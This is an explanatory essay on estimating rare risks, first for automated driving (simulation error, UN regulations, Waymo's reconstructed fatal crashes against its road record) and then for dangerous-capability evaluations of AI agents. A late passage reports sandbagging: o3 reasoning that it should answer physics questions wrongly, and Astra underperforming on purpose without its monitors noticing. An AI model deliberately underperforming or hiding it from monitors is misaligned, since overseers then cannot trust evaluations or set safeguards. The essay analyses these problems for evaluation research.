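For cut-ins, the simulation error $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$ is about 5% of the crash probability, and the error from limited data $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ is about 73%. An evaluator who reported only the simulation error would make the estimate look about 15 times more precise than it is. Running more simulations would barely reduce the total error. If the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, cutting it from 75% of the risk to 10% would take about 3,500 hours of recordings. A safer system would need more, because its crashes would lie further out in the tail of the distribution.

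After about 37 hours of recordings, a car travelling at 100 km/h came up behind another doing 41 km/h. Adding that single event noticeably raised the estimated risk of approaching a slower car.

The estimated crash probabilities also tended to fall as the researchers added data. With fewer recordings, the bell curves have to be wider, which puts more probability in the dangerous tail. The standard errors don't account for this bias, for errors in the simulator, or for the effect of describing a cut-in by just two speeds and a gap.

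### How rare is still foreseeable?

The regulation's other key word, "foreseeable", is a question about frequency too. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose setting a threshold $\epsilon$, in events per hour, and finding the range of speeds and gaps for which

$$r \times P(\text{outside the range}) = \epsilon.$$

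Developers would have to design for everything inside the range. At 4.7 cut-ins per hour and a threshold of one event per 10,000 hours, the range must contain all but 1 in 47,000 cut-ins. A few hundred recordings can't show directly where that limit lies. The paper therefore offers extreme value theory as another way to extrapolate, using only the most extreme recordings. To define "preventable", it replaces the regulation's reference drivers, which classify each cut-in as either preventable or not, with one whose responses vary at random. Each cut-in then has a probability that a skilled driver would avoid a collision.

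Each kind of scenario has its own threshold, so the thresholds add up. With 100 kinds, each limited to one event per 10,000 hours, a car would meet something outside its design range about once every 100 hours. Many of those events might still end safely, but a crash in any of them would count as unforeseeable.

### Scenarios nobody listed

The total risk is a sum over the kinds of scenario the evaluator included. A kind that nobody listed, perhaps a mattress sliding off a trailer, adds nothing to the sum, however often it causes crashes. This is again the problem of missing failure modes, but here no distribution covers the missing cases, so more simulation cannot find them.

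De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge the gap and point to statistical work on a similar problem in ecology, estimating how many species remain unseen. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 10,000 recorded scenarios include 5 whose kind appears only once, about 1 in 2,000 future scenarios will be of a new kind. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous those scenarios will be. It also requires someone to recognise a new kind in the recordings. The TNO researchers find scenarios by searching for combinations of labels such as "lane change" and "leading vehicle", and a search for known combinations will miss unknown ones.

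UN Regulation No. 157 allows automated lane keeping only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a barrier separates oncoming traffic. This rules out most roads, and with them many unexpected situations. Authorities can also ask about situations outside the main list of scenarios, including wrong-way drivers, worn lane markings and people directing traffic. These measures reduce the number of unforeseen situations, but nobody knows by how much.

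Manufacturers must also monitor cars after sale and report critical incidents. Rare situations come up quickly in a large fleet, though the manufacturer may first learn of one from a crash. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, something that happens once per million hours of driving will occur about every ten days.

### Evidence that the simulator matches the road

Regulation No. 157 lets manufacturers use simulation to support their safety case, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or a road. They must show that the simulator is valid for the scenario in question and that its results agree with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the prescribed track and road tests, and authorities may use the results of those tests to check the simulator. Simulation is most useful where physical tests are hardest to run, so the most dangerous scenarios are likely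 to have the least physical test data for checking the simulator.

In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that the International Organization for Standardization had published a new standard, ISO/PAS 34506. It gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for judging a simulator by how well it performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. How testers use it matters because a simulator might accurately reproduce braking on a dry road but not the low sun that blinded OpenPilot's camera.

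The standard is meant to support a much broader UN rule, Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems in cars, buses and lorries. The UN's vehicle-rules forum approved the text in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

The new regulation moves away from fixed scenarios. A UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must show that their simulators, track tests and road tests are credible. The assessor then runs confirmatory tests.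 GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanatory note that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. The note would let assessors run these tests in simulation too, within the range of conditions the simulator can handle.

This approach leaves more room for risk estimates like TNO's, and monitoring cars in service could provide the check they lack. A manufacturer would have to state its expected crash rate before the cars go on sale, because otherwise monitoring can reveal new faults but can't show whether the original estimate was right.

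The benchmark is still a competent and careful human driver. A UN working group is due to discuss how to assess a system against that driver when it meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

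## Waymo's predictions from reconstructed crashes and its later record

In 2020 Waymo's taxis drove only about 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver. In early 2021 the company tested its software on simulated versions of real fatal crashes. It has since published a long record of driverless miles, so the simulated results can be compared with real ones.

The simulations come from Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, a study by Waymo's own researchers.

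### Rebuilding ten years of fatal crashes

The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo runs its taxis. They obtained police reports and other evidence for 92 of them and dropped one because the road had changed too much. An outside engineering firm worked out the path and speed of each vehicle in the remaining 91, without knowing that Waymo was involved or what the reconstructions were for.

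In each crash, the researchers identified an initiator, who made the first unexpected move (such as turning left across oncoming traffic), and usually a responder, who had to react. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They could replace only the drivers of ordinary passenger vehicles, on mapped roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. That left 72 crashes, with 52 initiators and 39 responders to replace.

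The researchers had to set the timing carefully because the software drives differently from the people it replaces. If the original driver approached a junction at 20 mph over the limit, a car that started from the same place and obeyed the limit would arrive after the other vehicle had gone. The simulation would wrongly count this as an avoided crash. The researchers therefore adjusted the starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They placed Waymo's car too far back to detect the other vehicle, then let it drive normally. The other driver never reacted, which usually makes a crash harder to avoid, though traffic that cannot react can also distort a result.

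### Results in each role

When the software replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes without braking or swerving hard. It stopped at red lights, waited for a safe gap before turning and stayed in its lane. This test is close to a check that the software obeys traffic rules, since many of the original drivers crashed by breaking them. It shows that the software doesn't repeat those mistakes, but doesn't measure how often it makes others.

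The responder's role is a harder test. The software avoided 32 of the 39 crashes (82%), made 4 less severe (10%) and left 3 unchanged (8%). Even if the 39 were a random sample of the conflicts Waymo's cars will meet, the true share avoided could range from about two thirds to nine tenths.

All four of the less severe crashes involved a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the risk from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, once while the Waymo car was waiting at a red light.

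In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided, the software didn't need to brake or swerve hard. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that the original drivers may have been distracted and missed a chance to slow down early. They also acknowledge that police evidence rarely shows the surrounding traffic. A van that had hidden the turning car from the original driver would be missing from the simulation, which would make the software's task easier.

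### An attentive driver in the same conflicts

The original drivers are a low standard for comparison, because every one of them crashed. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, therefore compared the software with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Unlike any real driver, NIEON never looks away. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the signs of danger build up, whereas the simulated driver in UN Regulation No. 157 reacts after a fixed delay. NIEON then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared and can also swerve.

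NIEON takes over from Waymo's software only once a conflict has begun, so it starts with the speed and position the software chose. The researchers compared the two in the 16 conflicts where the software had needed to brake or swerve hard. The software avoided 12 crashes and reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

The difference between 12 and 10 conflicts could easily be chance. The injury estimates are more informative. In all six conflicts where Waymo's software, NIEON or both crashed, the estimated injury risk was lower with Waymo's software, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six, NIEON hadn't begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

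The comparison covers how a driver reacts to a conflict, but not how cautiously they drive beforehand. Nobody knows whether an attentive person would also have slowed down early enough in the 20 cases that Waymo's software resolved without a hard manoeuvre, because NIEON was not used to simulate that earlier driving. Starting from the software's speed can also put NIEON at a disadvantage. In one conflict, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit and the software at the limit, so NIEON hit the other vehicle slightly faster than the original driver had.

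### 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect if human drivers covered the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
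|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

(The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they reflect only the chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.)

The newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million of these miles. The largest reduction compared with the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

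Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, reached a similar result in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until June 2025, companies that ran driverless cars had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the reports and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

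The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports, and its results apply only to the places and software it covered. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. But the company says it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately from serious injuries.

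In the IIHS figures, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in 1.1 fatal crashes on average over the 50 million Waymo miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have a one in three chance of the same result.

At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles. Waymo's rate would be significantly lower if at most one of its three most serious crashes was fatal, but not if two or three were. Six is probably too high, because the human figure includes more driving on fast roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

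### Prediction beside outcome

Across both roles, Waymo's software avoided 84 of the 91 simulated crashes, or 92%. This is close to the 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries on the road. A comparison by crash type is more demanding:

| Type of crash | Simulated fatal crashes avoided | Injury crashes on the road, against the number expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 15 against 404 | 96% (94–98%) |
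| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 2 against 72 | 97% (90–99.7%) |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 7 against 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 9 against 65 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Rear-end | 2 of 5 | 88 against 169 | 48% (36–58%) |

The software did worst in rear-end crashes in the simulations, and Waymo's advantage on the road is also smallest in these crashes, although the categories don't match exactly because Waymo's road figures count motorcycle crashes separately. In the simulations, the software never hit a car ahead but could do nothing about cars hitting it from behind. Teoh and colleagues found much the same split. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and the interval for the 40% figure includes zero.

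*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data and so can include companies other than Waymo. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share), as did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). The second result is less certain because it relies on a language model's reading of the crash reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them.

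This agreement is real but not very surprising. Jang notes that a study of Californian test reports from 2014 to 2017 had already found that most crashes involving automated cars were rear-end collisions in which the automated car was in front. Anyone who knew this and that the software obeys traffic lights could have guessed the order of the table without reconstructing any crashes.

The table also shows an error in the other direction. The software avoided all 16 pedestrian crashes in the simulations, but Waymo's cars have had seven crashes that injured pedestrians. Some of these may have been unavoidable or involved situations that the Chandler records don't contain.

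### Different crashes, places and software

The simulations cover only fatal crashes, while nearly all of the road evidence concerns less serious ones. A system could prevent most deaths by never speeding or driving drunk and still have many minor collisions. The reductions do shrink as the definition of a crash broadens, from 95% for serious injuries to 68% for crashes serious enough to report to the police, although the 68% figure comes from a different study and period.

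Only about a third of Waymo's miles were in the Phoenix area, and Chandler is just one of its suburbs. The simulations used software from February 2021, but more than four fifths of the driverless miles came after 2024, so the road record mostly reflects much newer versions. If the simulations missed a fault in the 2021 software that Waymo later fixed, the recent record would not reveal it.

The human benchmark is also uncertain, especially in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, which multiplies its rate by about 1.5. This adjustment explains almost all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's estimate is still 3.6 times as high after accounting for it. Much of the remaining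 difference is probably geographic, because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Using Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, adjusted for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%.

Empty cars make the injury figures look better too, because nobody inside can get hurt. Jang estimates that they account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. But they can't explain the whole reduction in Waymo's crash rate, because crashes with airbag deployments are down by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

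### A failure that human records do not contain

Records of human crashes contain only situations in which people crashed, so they can leave out failures that an automated car might have but a person almost never would.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues, citing a 2024 NHTSA document, write that the dragging probably made the injuries worse. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

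A driver who knew that someone was under the car would be very unlikely to drive on, so even a complete record of human crashes might not include one like Cruise's. Waymo's method would have missed the danger even if the Chandler records had included a similar crash, because the researchers replaced only the first two parties to collide, and the Cruise car was the third. They also measured severity at the first impact, so dragging someone afterwards would not have affected the score.

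Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated cars may cause new kinds of crashes, and say that Waymo looks for these in other ways, including hazard analysis and large-scale simulated driving. We can't infer how often Waymo's cars fail like this from the Cruise crash, or Cruise's crash rate from Waymo's record. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police while Cruise's cars were driving with no human on board, but they couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise didn't publish the necessary mileage.

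### Why a matching percentage is not a validated rate

To turn the simulated results into a crash rate, one needs two quantities that the simulations don't measure. Let $a$ be the share of human crashes that the software would avoid, and $k$ how often it meets those dangerous situations, relative to a human driver. Let $s$ be the rate of new kinds of crash that automation introduces, as a fraction of the human crash rate. The software's crash rate, relative to the human one, is then

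$$\rho = k(1-a) + s.$$

The reconstructions estimate only $a$. With $a = 0.92$, $k = 1$ and $s = 0$, the software would crash at 8% of the human rate. The rate would be the same if the software avoided 95% of human crashes but added new ones at 3% of the human rate, or if it avoided only 84% but met half as many dangerous situations. All three combinations fit Waymo's record on serious injuries equally well.

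There is no strong reason to expect $k$ to equal 1. Scanlon and colleagues point out that some drivers may have turned across the path of an oncoming speeding car because they misjudged its speed. Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, so they might face fewer such turns. But other drivers might misread an automated car's intentions, which would create new conflicts.

Scanlon and colleagues warned against treating their results as a comprehensive estimate of safety, and they didn't publish the 92% figure as a forecast. They gave no expected crash rate to check against the later record, but that record does support the narrower claim that the software avoids many of the crashes that human drivers cause.

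Waymo's road record directly limits estimates of its total serious-injury rate, which is probably no more than about 15% of the human rate in the areas where it drives. New kinds of crash therefore can't add more than that, whatever the values of $a$ and $k$. There is no comparably tight limit for deaths, and for deaths Waymo still cites the Chandler reconstructions as evidence of its cars' potential.

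## Estimating rare dangerous capabilities in AI agents

Waymo's safety record comes from counting real crashes. Measuring the danger of an AI model the same way would mean waiting for people to carry out attacks with it, and some of the possible harms would be unacceptable even once. Developers therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer system or help someone make a biological weapon, when an evaluator helps or pushes it to try.

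A crash estimate is meant to be accurate, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to put an upper limit on what a skilled user could get the model to do. Underestimating is therefore worse than overestimating, because it can lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs, while overestimating leads to unnecessary restrictions.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into bringing out the most a model can do, for example by giving it better instructions, more tools, more time or repeated attempts. One genuine success proves that the model has a capability, but a failure is evidence that the model lacks it only if the elicitation was about as strong as anything a determined user would manage.

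If an agent fails at a task 100 times out of 100, its success rate is probably below 3% by the $3/n$ bound, but the bound applies only to the same instructions, tools and time limit. Even a much lower rate may be dangerous, because an attacker can often keep trying. If the agent succeeds once in 500 attempts on average, an evaluator who runs it 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who runs it 1,000 times has an 86% chance of at least one.

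### Multiplying the steps

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating success rates too low to observe directly. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods on tasks where they could count the successes.

The milestone method divides a task into subtasks that the agent must complete in a fixed order. If $M_i$ means completing milestone $i$, the estimated success rate is

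$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i).$$

To measure each factor, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already completed the earlier milestones. The starting point can be a solution written by a person or the state the agent reached in an earlier successful run.

Suppose a task has three equally long steps, and the agent gets through each one 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 1,000 attempts on average, so 100 full runs have a 90% chance of producing no success. Running each step 100 times and multiplying the three success rates takes about as long and gives an estimate with 34 times less variance. Norden and colleagues saved effort in a similar way when they used multilevel splitting to estimate OpenPilot's failure rate through a series of increasingly strict thresholds.

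Højmark and colleagues used ten harmless tasks, mostly taken from GAIA, a collection of problems for AI assistants. The agents had to run code, use a terminal and solve logic or maths problems. Most agents ran on GPT-4o, but those for some of the easier tasks ran on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers ran each full task and each milestone 100 times, then graded the full runs in two ways.

Under idealised grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone, in the right order. The true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for one of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks. The method's estimates were consistently too low. For example, in a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the agent found the final answer in 79% of runs, but the milestone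 estimate was 39%.

The estimate is too low because it counts only one route to success. An agent may complete the milestones in a different order, skip one, guess an intermediate answer or solve the problem in a way the evaluator didn't foresee. This is the coverage problem from the driving simulations, and running more trials doesn't fix it.

The bias is probably worse for real attacks, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural order, while someone breaking into a company's network can choose among many routes. Their experiment doesn't show how much worse, because it didn't test capabilities as rare as one in a million. Their agents solved even the hardest task in about 3% of runs.

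The choice of starting point can make the estimate too low or too high. On the hardest task, the agent completed the first milestone in only 7 of 100 runs, and its work in those runs was poor. Starting the second milestone from that work gave an overall estimate of 0.1%, while starting it from a human solution gave 4.3%. The true rate under idealised grading was 1%.

### Charging for an expert's help

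Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks where the agent gets stuck. At each step the model proposes $N$ possible actions, which the evaluator sorts from most to least probable. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking action number $i$ counts as giving the agent $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of information, which is 1 bit for the first action, 2.6 for the second and 6.8 for the tenth.

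Converting the bits back into a probability gives

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)},$$

where $i_j$ is the position of the action chosen at step $j$. The factors for positions 1, 2, 3 and so on are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1 if the list continues forever.

Suppose a task has ten easy steps, and almost any action the model proposes will work. The expert picks the first action every time, so the estimate is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%, even though the true success rate is close to 100%.

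In one of the experiment's ten tasks, the agent had to submit the number 1, then repeatedly double it and submit the result. The agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%. The estimate was higher, at 0.8%, for the hardest task, which the agent solved in only 3% of runs. Across all ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found little correlation between the estimates and the true success rates.

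They explain the error using importance sampling. The expert's choices act as a proposal distribution in which helpful actions are more common than usual, so each choice needs an importance weight. At an easy step the expert changes almost nothing, so the weight should be close to 1, but the method never uses a weight above 1/2.

For hard steps the weight is much more reasonable. Suppose a share $s$ of the model's proposed actions would help and, for simplicity, that they appear in random order. If a search that finds no helpful action counts as zero, the average factor for the step is

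$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s(1-s)^{i-1}}{i(i+1)}.$$

With ten proposals per step, the estimate for a step is 0.9% when 1% of actions help, which is nearly right. It is 31% when half of them help and 50% when all of them do. Most of the error therefore comes from easy steps, such as opening a file or running a program, which are common in long computer tasks. Adding a trivial step at the end of a task halves the estimate for the whole task, even though the task is no harder.

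One possible fix is for the expert to count how many of the proposed actions would make progress and use that share as the factor. When the researchers tried this, the estimate for the doubling task rose to 98%. This method still treats any unhelpful action as ruining the attempt, which is wrong for an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes. For some kinds of model output, evaluators can calculate the correct weights from the model's own probabilities instead of guessing.

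### Getting the most out of a model

In more recent evaluations, developers have mostly tried to make success common enough to observe. Two examples from September 2026 are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test that counts a refusal as a failure at the task underestimates what a user could get by talking the model out of refusing. Both companies therefore run some tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks this training.

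OpenAI also adjusts scores for refusals. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% threshold that OpenAI had taken from human experts. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%, also above the threshold.

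A helpful-only model can differ from the released model in capability as well as in how often it refuses. Anthropic's helpful-only version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that it had weaker scientific judgement than the released model. On one OpenAI test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, but the helpful-only version did slightly better on a test about viruses entering cells. Testing both versions and using the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test, is a sensible precaution.

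Agents also stop too early. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. When the model stopped before reaching full control, the test software prompted it to keep trying. This raised its average from 11.8 to 12.6 of the 16 stages. The gain is small, but the prompt takes almost no effort, so an attacker would surely use it.

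Some failures have nothing to do with the model. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from many evaluations of AI agents. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. Supplying a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug in one set of tasks led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as evaluators let them generate more text, even after the limit had increased by several orders of magnitude. A failure may therefore only mean that the agent reached its text limit.

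Tests can also overestimate a model's capabilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI believes that knowledge of past vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. When setting safeguards, overestimating a capability is safer than underestimating it, but a test on which every new model scores 100% can't show which of them is more dangerous.

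### A failed attack and a successful one

The Astra evaluations include an example of how much a negative result depends on the test. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but it didn't break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges.

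In a different test, OpenAI's own experts gave Astra access to the web and up to 64 helper agents working in parallel. They supervised the model but offered it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

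The targets differed, so elicitation may not explain all of the difference in results. But someone who had seen only Irregular's result might have concluded that hardened systems were beyond Astra's abilities. Seven failures are also weak evidence, because even if the challenges were a random sample of equally hard targets, seven failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 35%.

OpenAI describes all its capability results as lower bounds, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal greater capabilities. This is the right way to read them, but a developer who wants to release a model with fewer safeguards needs an upper bound on what it can do.

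### Deciding that a model falls short

Developers make these decisions by setting capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the developer has to apply particular safeguards. These are some of the thresholds that the two companies considered in September 2026, in simplified form:

| Model | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | High, biology and chemistry: gives novices meaningful help with known threats | Yes, as a precaution |
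| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, biology and chemistry: helps experts develop new, highly dangerous threats, or does all the work without people | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on them | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons | Yes, as a precaution |
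| Mythos 5.1 | CB-2: replaces the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new weapons | No |

The companies set these thresholds themselves and sometimes change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. The companies can also choose different standards for the same test. On a set of virology questions written by SecureBio, Anthropic compares its models with the average expert, who scored 22%, while OpenAI compares its models with an expert at about the 80th percentile, who scored 31%. Astra and Mythos 5.1 both scored above 55%.

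Both companies say they lean towards caution when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1, but applies the safeguards. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a new model. Under this approach, a developer adds protection unless it has evidence that a model falls short of a threshold.

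The verdict that Mythos 5.1 doesn't meet CB-2 is much harder to justify. Anthropic relied heavily on experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved them meaningful time. None of the experts gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The experts found that the model seldom had new ideas, made overly optimistic plans and presented guesses as figures.

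The ratings also depend heavily on who is asking. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. If Anthropic had consulted only the third, it would have concluded that the model was useless for chemical weapons. Anthropic says that better prompts and tools improved some of the weaknesses, but that the lack of ideas and knowledge persisted despite sustained effort. That persistence is the right kind of evidence for a negative verdict, but Anthropic also says that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model.

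Another of Anthropic's exercises supports the opposite conclusion. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the other teams', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few to measure the difference, and defending crops differs from designing a weapon. Still, the exercise suggests that the model can replace a lot of specialist knowledge, which is close to what CB-2 covers.

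OpenAI's negative finding on biology rests on four tests of narrower skills, such as predicting which altered viral shells will assemble properly. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says three were difficult to set. It based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Failing such a test rules out the larger danger only if nobody can work around the missing skill. The milestone method makes the same assumption, and it underestimated success because agents found other ways to succeed. For example, in one of the tests that OpenAI is retiring, DNA sequences designed by Astra were better than those from Ledidi, a freely available design program, only 11% of the time. But an agent that could run Ledidi wouldn't need to design the sequences itself.

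Anthropic's evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research includes its staff's extensive use of the model in their own work before its release. The model didn't seem close to replacing them. Because these staff are skilled and have a strong interest in getting the model to succeed on real tasks, their use elicits its capabilities better than most tests do. METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model over ten working days and cautiously concluded that it probably can't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

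All of these negative results depend on the assumption that the model was trying. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs worse than it can. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would count against it. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors detecting it, at least when researchers pushed it to evade them. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but that finding is weaker evidence if a model can hide its sandbagging.

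### From capability to actual harm

A model that can carry out an attack doesn't cause one until someone, or the model itself, tries. For misuse by people, the expected number of successful attacks per year is roughly

$$R = \sum_a n_a\,s_a\,c_a\,d_a,$$

where $a$ is a type of attacker, such as a criminal gang or a lone novice. The number of attempts per year is $n_a$, and $s_a$ is the share that get past the model's safeguards. Of those, a share $c_a$ produce a workable attack, and defenders fail to stop a share $d_a$ of the workable attacks. A dangerous-capability evaluation provides evidence about $c_a$ only.

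Suppose one type of attacker makes 1,000 attempts a year. If 1% get past the safeguards, half of those produce a workable attack and defenders miss 10% of the attacks, we should expect one success every two years. If someone then publishes a reliable way around the safeguards and 20% of attempts get past them, we should expect ten successes a year, even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

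Evaluators have to estimate risk separately for each type of attacker, because a skilled group is more likely than a novice to get past the safeguards, make good use of the model and avoid detection. Since these probabilities tend to rise together, multiplying their averages across all attackers would underestimate the risk.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has stronger safeguards. On most interfaces, when these safeguards flag a request about cyberattacks, an older, weaker model answers instead. A capability test of the underlying model therefore gives the same result for both products, even though their risks in deployment differ. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept this arrangement for the versions it released in November.

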